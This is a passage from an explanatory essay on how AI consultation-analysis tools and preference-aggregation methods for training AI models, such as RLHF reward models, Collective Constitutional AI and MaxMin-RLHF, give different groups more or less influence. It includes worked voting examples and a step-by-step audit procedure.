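To see whether Consult's errors would change the overall findings of the benefits evaluation, the Incubator for AI ranked the themes by frequency, first using Consult's labels and then the reviewers'. It left out themes with fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. The remaining 140 themes moved by half a place on average between the two rankings, and none moved more than three places. The cutoff was sensible because a few extra labels can move a rare theme a long way, but it means the result gives no reassurance about smaller themes, including ones like the platforms. The Scottish evaluation had no such cutoff, and some of its themes moved by up to five places.

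The 5% figure also affects how officials check CAT's themes. They read a random sample of responses to look for anything CAT missed, and a calculator suggests how many to read. In the department's example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives 95% confidence of seeing all 15 main themes, if each appears in at least 5% of responses. The department acknowledges that the results are sensitive to that assumption. A sample of 120 would almost certainly include someone who mentions the platforms, but it could easily miss a point that 1% of people make.

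The golden insights give rare points another chance to reach officials. In the live pilots, the final lists contained 749 of them, compared with 480 main themes. CAT had found 90% of the golden insights too, but this figure mostly measures whether officials accepted what CAT offered. If five people out of 25,600 make a point, a random sample of 120 has about a 2% chance of including any of them, so officials would rarely notice that CAT had missed it. A busy minister could also easily skip the whole list of golden insights, which averaged 64 per question in the driving-test consultation.

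A more direct remedy is to report how common each theme is within each group of respondents. The platforms would then appear as a concern of 80% of wheelchair users. CAT can already extract separate themes for different types of respondent, such as organisations and members of the public. An office can only report themes this way for groups it has asked about, and a single question about disability wouldn't be enough here, because it would group wheelchair users with people who have hearing loss or depression.

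The department's own bias analysis has a similar limitation. It found no consistent differences in F1 by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language across 3,612 answers, but it had too few respondents to compare types of disability. The analysis also used a human-written list of themes, so it couldn't test whether CAT overlooks some groups' concerns when it writes the list itself.

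### How broad a theme should be

Someone also has to decide how much ground each theme covers, and this can reverse a ranking without any change in what people said. Suppose that of 1,000 people who respond to a plan for a new tram line, 400 object to its cost and 250 to its safety. If each of the 400 makes only one specific complaint about cost, the ranking depends on how finely the analyst divides those complaints:

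| Treatment of cost | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One theme | Cost 400, safety 250 |
| Three themes | Safety 250, fares 160, construction 130, maintenance 110 |
| Nine themes of about 44 each | Safety 250, with every cost theme below a 5% floor |

A count of themes lacks independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option can change which option wins. With nine themes, the most common objection disappears from the report.

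Merging complaints into broader themes can help a small group or hide it. If 30 parents with pushchairs and 40 other people complain that they can't board from the bus platforms, a theme called "step-free access" has 70 supporters and meets the minimum size. But a theme called "design of stops" might combine their complaints with those of people who dislike the colour of the shelters, and an official reading it would not know that some people can't board the bus.

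Some officials who reviewed CAT's themes struggled to decide between one general theme on accessible travel and a separate one for each mode of transport. In Scotland, officials split a theme about all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one for each characteristic. This makes each group easier to see, but each new theme has a smaller count than the combined one. When the Department for Transport tried CAT on old consultations, it found that human analysts had sometimes used very general themes, such as "Benefits (general)", where CAT listed specific benefits.

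Other studies disagree on whether language models sort text into broader or narrower themes than people do. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a human analyst sorted detailed labels into 19 themes, while the automated process produced ten, a few of them very large. This is possibly because the process compared each new label with existing themes, which favours adding to an old theme over starting a new one. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), by contrast, experts found some of the model's themes fragmented and suggested merging overlapping ones.

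Models may also tend to leave out a particular kind of theme. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared nine human themes with six from each of two versions of GPT-4o. A third of the human themes were missing from both. The human analysts emphasized emotional distress and personal context more, while the models focused more on systems and procedures. This is one small comparison using an old model. But if the pattern held in a consultation on benefits, people who described what a cut would do to their lives would lose influence to people who discussed how the system works.

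Older clustering software can leave some people's answers out of the themes altogether. *In your own words* (2026) applied a common program, BERTopic, to survey answers in which people described their race, gender or sexual orientation. The program treated between 17% and 30% of the answers as noise and gave them no theme. The paper's own method keeps every answer in the results and marks those that don't strongly express any theme, so an analyst can see how many there are.

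Themes have no correct size. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (2025) gives the example of remarks about a camera, where one broad theme could hide the difference between people who felt watched and people who were concerned about image quality. An office can avoid relying on a single level by nesting its themes. For example, it could report that 400 people objected to cost, and that 160 of them mentioned fares, 130 construction and 110 maintenance. The Department for Transport plans to explore such a hierarchy. The office should count each person once at every level, because adding up the smaller themes would double-count anyone who mentioned both fares and maintenance.

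### Minority views in written summaries

Many decision-makers want a page of prose instead of a table. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most detailed test of whether language models write such summaries fairly. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on criteria including how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

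To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to find opinions that were unlike the others. They then compared how well the summaries represented each minority and everyone else:

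| Minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions found by software | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. A gap of 0.08 is fairly large on this scale, since the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

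The software flagged some opinions as minority views, and some people felt they were in a minority. These two groups overlapped by less than 10%, and neither is quite a constituency. One person whose opinion the software flagged used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data, which many others had said too.

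The small model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model reached only 0.20. The small model might give lower scores to hesitant or unusual writing even when a summary covers the writer's point. The study is decent evidence that models from 2025 tended to favour common views, but it doesn't show how much influence any particular group lost.

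Later papers sometimes overstate the study's findings. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites it as showing that summaries also depend on the order of the opinions, but the study's detailed results show no meaningful effect of order.

#### Possible remedies

One remedy is to prompt the model to work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found in *REFER* that this made summaries fairer, especially with larger models and stronger instructions to reason. It should stop a model from presenting a 90–10 split as an even one. It may help less with rare points, because a model could leave out the platforms precisely because only 4% of people mentioned them.

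*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that some prompting methods may still favour dominant views, and proposes combining people's beliefs in a separate step before the model writes the summary. An office could then check the combined list to see whether a point was lost before or during the writing.

Any attempt to make summaries fairer needs a definition of fairness, and that definition affects how much weight each view gets. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), people compared summaries of product reviews and chose the one that "equally covers negative and positive opinions". Suppose 90% of respondents opposed a plan and an office applied that criterion literally, giving each side half of the summary. Supporters would have a weight of 5 (50% of the summary for 10% of respondents), and opponents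 a weight of 0.56. That could suit an official who wants to understand both sides, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know how popular the plan is.

English councils have used PlanAI to summarise responses to local development plans. According to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the UK's housing ministry (MHCLG), the tool gives an impartial account with no "weighting of views". Yet some of its reports at first didn't distinguish between issues that many people had raised and issues that few had, and the teams working on it had to adjust it. Omitting numbers from a report can lead readers to treat all issues as equally common, while including them gives more weight to the common ones. The weighting also depends on whether comments or respondents are counted. Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, so counting comments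 would give more weight to people who sent several.

### Would people do any better?

In fairness, human analysts also sample and leave things out, whereas Consult and CAT process every response. Some of the CAT themes that matched nothing on the human lists may well be points that people overlooked.

People can also remove points that the software found. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 responses as "Other", often because they thought the list lacked a theme that fit, while Consult used that label only 47 times. When the reviewers went back to these responses, they often found that the point had been in Consult's original long list but was dropped when the software and the officials shortened it. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less.

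Comparisons with people still need some care. The UK government reports that, in the review of the water industry, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But agreeing with at least one of two groups is much easier than agreeing with a particular one. If the groups disagree about whether a single theme applies, any answer Consult gives will match one of them.

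The reply shows that going back to manual analysis wouldn't solve the problem. But small groups may still do better under one method than the other, and none of these evaluations checked how often each method reports their concerns. A department could check this fairly cheaply by choosing a few points that mattered to small groups in an old consultation and seeing whether they appear in the manual report and in the software's.

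The public seems to want people to stay involved in analysing consultation responses. In *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, the UK research foundation Nesta describes sessions in which 144 people discussed Consult. Most were positive about it, but 85% thought human oversight was a necessary safeguard, and many doubted that AI could handle slang, sarcasm or strong emotion. Nesta advises departments to record how they decided on their themes.

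Checking the labels on a random sample of responses will catch wrong labels, but it won't reveal a missing theme unless reviewers also look for points that the list of themes doesn't cover. The Department for Transport recommends that reviewers concentrate on the themes instead of the labels, which seems right. They could start with the themes the software merged or dropped, then read the responses that have no theme.

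## Combining people's preferences to shape AI models

A training process can only use exact instructions or numbers, so AI companies that consult the public have to settle how much each opinion counts, even if they never discuss it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published enough detail to show where they made some of these choices.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of an Anthropic model that differed only in their constitutions. One used the company's standard principles, and the other used principles drawn from a public vote on Polis.

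The 1,002 participants matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools couldn't match them by race. The researchers also screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. That figure also suggests the filter could have removed a large minority, and people unfamiliar with chatbots may want different things from them.

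Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Most reasons for removal were routine, such as duplication and nonsense. But the moderators also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Removing these requests makes sense for training, but readers can't tell from the final list how many people wanted such things.

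To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used group-informed consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups, of which Polis had found two. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 75% in the other scores 0.71 and would be excluded. If the first group had 80% of the participants, that statement would be excluded despite 91% agreement overall.

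The 0.723 cutoff resulted from matching the length of Anthropic's standard constitution. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the researchers would have included more of the public's statements.

Three people then merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several participants had submitted it. Repetition matters because constitutional AI repeatedly draws principles from the list during training, and an idea that appears in several principles comes up more often. (Anthropic's standard constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.) After merging, principles with consensus scores of 0.96 and 0.73 each appear once, while a statement with 0.72 has no influence.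 The researchers mention the alternative of keeping every statement and drawing the popular ones more often.

The last step was to reword the statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original could mean that ordinary politeness is enough, but the instruction always favours the more respectful of two answers.

The public's model showed less social bias than the standard one on all nine dimensions of a common test, and did about equally well at maths and language. It matched the survey answers of every US political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution. Without one, no one can tell whose principles most influenced the model's behaviour.

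### OpenAI's rankings and ratings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. Participants had to read English but could give their explanations in their own language.

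To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may be inflated, because the model had been trained on data about human preferences. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

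Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. Participants could get a subject considered, but they had no vote on the outcome, and nobody asked them whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

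There is a decent argument for keeping the final decision inside the company, because someone who ranks four answers to one political question isn't considering what would happen if millions of people used the model for targeted persuasion. But internal review is also the step where it is hardest to measure how much weight a group's preferences receive. The work also focused on preferences the crowd shared, which left little room for a concern that mattered to only a few participants.

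#### One author against sixteen raters

In the same study, participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For each prompt, they rated six criteria that the researchers supplied and could add their own. Nobody else saw these additions, so each one has a rating only from the participant who wrote it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the ratings into scores for OpenAI's models.

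An answer earns points for every criterion it meets, and the number of points depends on the average rating and how many people gave one:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people rate a supplied criterion and their average rating is 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 is also worth 10 points, so that person has as much influence through it as the 16 raters have together through theirs. Prompts have 15.4 criteria on average, so most criteria probably have a single rater.

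Taking the fourth root is a compromise, like taking the square root of the number of identical letters, but it favours small numbers even more. One argument for it here is that only the person who wrote in a criterion could rate it, so a single rating doesn't mean that only one person cared about it. A better solution would be to show new criteria to other participants, as Polis does with new statements.

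Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither criterion. The researchers acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

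To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time with either version of the scores, and the two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. The weighting doesn't seem to have mattered much for these answers, but they were all either one popular answer or rewrites of it. The weighting could matter more for answers that differ more.

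### How strongly people feel

Ratings let people express how much they care, which a simple vote can't do. Suppose 60 people rate option X at +2 and option Y at −2, while 40 rate X at −9 and Y at +9.

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw ratings | −240 | +240 | Y |
| Count heads | 60 | 40 | X |
| Rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, then add | 60 | 40 | X |
| Take the median rating | +2 | −2 | X |

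In the first row, each of the 40 moves the result by 18 points, and each of the 60 moves it by four. Together, the 40 have three quarters of the influence, so their effective weight is 1.9, compared with 0.42 for the 60.

The case for adding raw ratings is that the 40 may really have more to lose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving out this information is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it could deprive poorer students of the chance to go to college. Any rule that ignores the size of these effects will get this case wrong.

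Nobody can check whether one person's 9 means the same as another's. Some people use the ends of every scale and others never do, so adding raw ratings gives the first group more influence. CoVal has this problem because it averages raw ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

People can also exaggerate to sway the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that person wanted. The median stays at 6 because it doesn't depend on how far anyone is from the middle. For the same reason, using the median can't protect the poorer students either.

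Rescaling each person's ratings, or *normalisation*, stops emphatic people from dominating, but it gives someone who barely cares the same influence as someone whose future depends on the result. It also makes the weight of a person's preference between two options depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the organisers add an option Z, which the 60 rate at −10 and the 40 at 0. The 60 now use most of their range to reject Z, so the gap between X and Y in their rescaled ratings shrinks from 1 to a third. The totals become 60 for X, 80 for Y and 20 for Z, so Y wins even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

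None of these rules is right for every purpose. For something like the Pell Grant question, developers would probably do better to find out how much the information matters to poorer students than to rely on how strongly people say they feel.

### Reward models count like Borda

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly avoids rating scales, because people only pick the better of two answers. The reward model turns these choices into a number for every answer. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that

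P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r(a) is the reward for answer a. A large difference in rewards means that people nearly always choose the same answer, and equal rewards mean a coin toss. The engineers look for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely.

This would be straightforward if everyone had the same preferences and made only random mistakes. When people disagree, the formula has to fit one set of rewards to all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these rewards rank the options in the same order as the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it.

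Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an equation that makes it easy to see why. The fitting process includes a small penalty λ on large rewards. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

observed average win rate = predicted average win rate + λ × reward

The right-hand side increases with an answer's reward, so an answer that wins more of its comparisons must have a higher reward. The model therefore ranks answers by their average win rate, which is the Borda count on a different scale.

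*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, red gets seven points, blue six and green two, so red wins even though most people prefer blue. That result is defensible because red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. Green's effect on the result is harder to defend, because nobody ranks green first, yet removing it would make blue win by three votes to two.

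The proof assumes that people compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any reward. Real data cover the pairs much less evenly. The standard fit also gives every comparison equal weight, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 100 unless engineers correct for it.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison. This may offer limited reassurance, because a single label is a poor guide to what the majority thinks. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a randomly chosen person's label will go against the majority 40% of the time.

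Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. If 60 people choose X and 40 choose Y, the data look the same whether the 40 care a little or a great deal. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the population's average rewards from comparisons, even with two people, two answers and unlimited data.

#### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda count at least guarantees that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer will rank higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features can fail even this test, which social choice theorists call *Pareto optimality*.

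Their proof starts with three answers scored on two features, which can be thought of as length and politeness. Answer a has a length of 2 and a politeness of 1, b has 1 and 1, and c has 0 and 0. In the example, 60% of people rank them a, b, c and 40% rank them c, b, a. The best-fitting rewards put b halfway between a and c. Going from c to b adds one unit of length and one of politeness, while going from b to a adds only one unit of length. Both steps raise the reward equally, so the model must give politeness no weight and base the reward on length alone.

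Yet all of these people could like politeness. The 60% might like both features, and the 40% might dislike length more than they like politeness. If one of two new answers is slightly politer and a tiny bit shorter, everyone prefers it, but the model ranks the other one higher. Adding this unanimous preference to the training data may not help, because the comparisons between the other answers can outweigh it.

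Ge and colleagues prove that every rule in a broad family, including Bradley–Terry, can fail in this way. The same rules also fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different rule that meets both standards by turning them into constraints that the rewards have to satisfy. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the method also ranks it first.

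How much this criticism matters depends on the reward model. It applies directly if engineers freeze a language model's internal features and train only a final layer on top. If they retrain the whole network, training can usually produce better features, and a fully flexible model fitted to balanced data would rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it. The proof shows only that failures are possible, not how often they happen.

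### Near-copies of an answer

In the colour example, an unpopular option changed the winner. A near-copy of an existing option can also change the winner, and near-copies are common when a chatbot writes the answers. Suppose 55 people prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. Someone then adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Answer | Borda points before | Borda points after |
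|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | 145 |
| B′ | – | 45 |

B now wins. A still beats both versions of B by 55 to 45, but B gets another 100 points for beating its copy. Borda therefore lacks independence of clones, as does a count of themes.

Copies of an option help it under Borda but can hurt it under other rules. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% want a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant gets the most first choices and wins under plurality voting.

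Procaccia and colleagues show that the standard way of fitting a reward model isn't robust to near-copies of answers, and they propose a weighted version. Each answer gets a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. When a near-copy of an answer is added, the two split roughly the weight that the original had before. The method then multiplies each comparison's importance by the weights of the two answers being compared.

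Suppose answer A beats answer B in 60% of comparisons and answer C in 60%, while B beats C in 75%. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A leads. Adding a copy of C leaves A at 60% but raises B to 63.3%, because B's 75% win rate against C now counts twice. If the two copies of C together count as one answer, B returns to 57.5% and A leads again.

The guarantee is that the change in rewards from adding an answer can be made as small as one likes if the new answer is similar enough to an existing one. It assumes that people judge similar answers similarly, so that choosing between two near-copies is almost a coin toss. The earlier example with B′ breaks this assumption because everyone consistently prefers B to its copy. Even if B and B′ share a weight, B has a weighted win rate of 60%, against 52.5% for A (counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie). An office or company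 with that kind of copy would need to merge the two answers or use another voting rule.

The method has other drawbacks. Someone has to decide what counts as the full range of possible answers and how to measure the distance between two texts. An answer unlike all the others gets a large weight, which helps if it expresses a neglected view but not if it is just strange. The theory also needs many comparisons of each pair of answers, but companies often generate new answers for each comparison.

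Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies of descriptions, the standard reward model's top-scoring topic changed from romance to art. The weighted model's scores stayed about the same. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often copies distort real training data.

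### Protecting the worst-off group

Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose a chatbot's users are 80% group A and 20% group B. One style of answer is worth 9 to people in A and 1 to people in B, and another is worth 6 to people in A and 5 to people in B. The first style has the higher average, at 7.4 against 5.8, but the second is better for group B, which does worse than A under either style.

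*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training models to pursue the second goal. The method sorts people into groups by their choices, fits a separate reward model to each group, and repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to raise whichever group's score is currently lowest.

They first trained a single reward model on different mixes of two groups' preferences, simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

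MaxMin-RLHF did better than a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mix. On one dataset, the two groups preferred its answers to the original chatbot's 57.5% and 60% of the time, compared with 55% and 45% for the single model. But the users who trained MaxMin-RLHF appear to have been evenly split between the groups. The fairer comparison is with a single model trained on an even split, which scored 56% and 52%, so the advantage is smaller.

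Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%. With less data, the method learned a poor reward model for the minority and then optimized heavily for that model. Their own version first learns what the groups have in common from everyone's choices, then learns only the differences from each group's own data.

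Focusing on the worst-off group raises the same problem as adding up ratings. To find that group, the software has to compare reward levels between groups, but Bradley–Terry only determines the differences in reward between answers. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group looks worst off. Designers therefore have to choose a common zero for all the groups, which determines whom the method protects.

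The goal is also open to challenge. At any moment, the training responds only to the group currently doing worst. A group with 20% of the users then has an effective weight of 5, and a group with 1% has an effective weight of 100. The extra weight can be justified if those people would otherwise get dangerous medical advice, but not if they just have unusual taste in jokes.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule for combining preferences deliberately, with help from social choice theory, though they don't favour one goal for every system. In one of their proposals, a jury rather than a single evaluator ranks each set of answers. A published voting rule combines the rankings, and engineers train the reward model on the result. This would make the hidden weight explicit, but each set of answers would need several people instead of one, so a company with the same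 budget would collect feedback on far fewer answers.

A cheaper version trains software to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and combines the predictions for a representative sample. This could reduce the influence of whoever happened to sign up as a rater. But it would rely on predictions about people who gave little or no feedback, and those predictions are presumably the least accurate.

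### More than one answer

Perhaps there is no good way to combine everyone's preferences, and developers shouldn't try. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two classic impossibility theorems to RLHF. Arrow's theorem shows that any method of combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions lets one person dictate the result. Sen's theorem shows that if a method accepts any set of preferences and respects unanimous ones, it can guarantee at most one person the right to decide a private matter for themselves.

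These theorems don't make every method equally bad, and countries still hold elections despite them. They do give some reason to let people decide for themselves where they can. A user who wants blunt answers can have them without imposing them on anyone else. OpenAI invests in personalisation for this reason and has suggested that it might one day offer several sets of defaults that reflect different values.

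Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems for different groups to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. They add that splitting isn't always possible, since a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals might conflict. A user's choice can also affect other people, as when someone asks for help with targeted political persuasion.

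Another option is to keep one model but let its answers vary. The model could list several common views on a controversial question. It could also choose between them at random, with probabilities that depend on people's preferences, which is roughly what *Jackpot!* recommends. If one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, the paper's rule always picks it. Randomness seems fine for a question about colours, but a user who asks about a medicine shouldn't get a minority view by chance.

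Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model learn a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of a learned range cut this to 13% and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The low end gives extra weight to people who dislike an answer. This is sensible for instructions for making a weapon, but on political questions it could favour answers so bland that nobody objects to them.

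*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pluralistic approaches change who votes together but don't by themselves solve the problems of combining votes. If a company trained a separate model for each country, it would still have to decide how much each person counts, and a small group within a country could lose influence in the same ways.

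## Measuring and disclosing the weights a pipeline produces

An office can measure how much influence its pipeline gives each group by changing one thing and running the pipeline again. Suppose a city proposes a limit on short-term holiday lets and receives 10,000 submissions: 6,000 copies of a template letter, 3,000 letters from homeowners in their own words, 900 submissions from small businesses and 100 from organisations. The city could count every submission equally, count each distinct text once, give each of the four groups a quarter of the weight, or read 500 submissions in full. For the last option, staff would read 300 homeowner letters and 100 small-business submissions chosen at random, all 100 submissions from organisations, and none of the template letters.

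Here is each group's share of the influence, with its effective weight in brackets:

| Pipeline | Signers | Homeowners | Small businesses | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone | 60% (1) | 30% (1) | 9% (1) | 1% (1) |
| Merge copies | 0.02% (0.0004) | 75% (2.5) | 22.5% (2.5) | 2.5% (2.5) |
| Equal weight per group | 25% (0.42) | 25% (0.83) | 25% (2.8) | 25% (25) |
| Read 500 in full | 0% (0) | 60% (2) | 20% (2.2) | 20% (20) |

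Signers are the group with the most influence in the first pipeline, and homeowners are in the second and fourth. No group has the most in the third. In all four pipelines, a single signer has no more influence than anyone else, a single organisation has no less than anyone else, and homeowners as a group have at least as much as small businesses or organisations do as groups.

The city will care more about what it can say about the limit. Suppose all the signers support it, along with 40% of homeowners, 30% of small businesses and 50% of organisations, and that the template also asks for a later start date, which 70% of homeowners, 80% of small businesses and 60% of organisations want too.

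| Result | Count everyone | Merge copies | Equal weight per group | Read 500 in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the limit | 75% | 38% | 55% | 40% |
| Support for a later start | 89% | 72% | 78% | 70% |

Whether the limit has majority support depends on the pipeline. The later start has a majority in all four, and would have one under any weighting of these groups, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest group's figure, which is 60%. An office should look for findings like this first, because people can accept them without agreeing on the weights.

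The four pipelines aren't equally suited to every purpose. If the city wants to measure participants' preferences, merging is the wrong method, and the 38% it produces is no reason to doubt the 75%.

### Auditing a real pipeline

A real pipeline has many more settings than this, so an audit needs some order.

1. Name the constituencies before looking at any results. Include groups that differ in how they take part, such as people who use templates, reply by post or write in a second language.
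2. List every threshold, category and default, including those that came with the software, and note who chose each one.
3. Rerun the pipeline under each reasonable alternative. An alternative is reasonable if someone could defend it given the purpose of the consultation.
4. Remove or alter one constituency's input, leave everything else alone, and record how the result moves.
5. Report each constituency's effective weight as a range.

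*Multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology, is a thorough way to do the third step. Researchers repeat an analysis with every combination of defensible choices and report all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts the method to machine learning, partly to prevent "fairness hacking", which means choosing the analysis that makes a system look fair. It also varies how researchers evaluate the system, because an auditor can make a pipeline look better than it is just as easily as its designer can.

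Six settings with three options each have 729 combinations. If each run cost £240, the price of sorting the water review's responses with Consult, testing them all would cost about £175,000. But many settings, such as the minimum size for a theme, only affect what happens after the language model has labelled the responses. If only one of the six requires relabelling the responses, the office needs just three runs of the model, for £720, plus staff time. It should also run the pipeline a few times with no changes, because language models can give different answers to the same input, and it shouldn't attribute a difference to a setting unless it is bigger than the differences between those unchanged runs.

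Few dockets would need all this. Marcum and Paine found that a small number of huge dockets receive much of the total comments, so an agency that audited only its largest dockets could cover a large share of its comments.

Removing a constituency is an easy test to understand, but it can miss a group with disproportionate weight. If the city counts everyone, leaving out the signers cuts support for the limit from 75% to 38%. If it merges copies, leaving out all 6,000 copies changes the result by 0.02 percentage points. The test reflects the signers' weight in both cases. But if the city gives each group equal weight, each organisation has 25 times its proportionate influence. Leaving out the organisations still only raises support from 55% to 57%, because their views are close to the average.

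Altering the input avoids this problem. If the organisations' support rose by 10 points, the city's result would rise by 2.5, which correctly shows that they have 25% of the influence. For a pipeline that produces themes, the auditor can copy the docket, add a new argument to 40 letters from one constituency, and see whether it reaches the final report. The auditor can then repeat the test with the same argument in 40 letters from another constituency and compare the results.

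The range in the fifth step should cover more than sampling error, or the report will look far more precise than it is. If staff read 500 submissions, the 40% support figure has a sampling margin of error of about 4 points, but the choice of pipeline moves it by 37 points. The weights also depend on uncertain categories. If 300 of the 900 small businesses turn out to be homeowners who let a spare room, the small businesses' effective weight in the third pipeline rises from 2.8 to 4.2.

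### When two steps cause one loss

Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only when two steps act together. Suppose the template also asks for an exemption for people who rent out their home while on holiday, and no other submission does. Merging the copies reduces the request from 6,000 mentions in 10,000 submissions to one mention in 4,001 texts. A rule that drops themes below 5% then removes the request from the report.

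Only the two steps together remove the point. Each step looks harmless if the auditor starts with neither and adds one, because the point stays in, but fully responsible if the auditor starts with both and removes one, because the point comes back.

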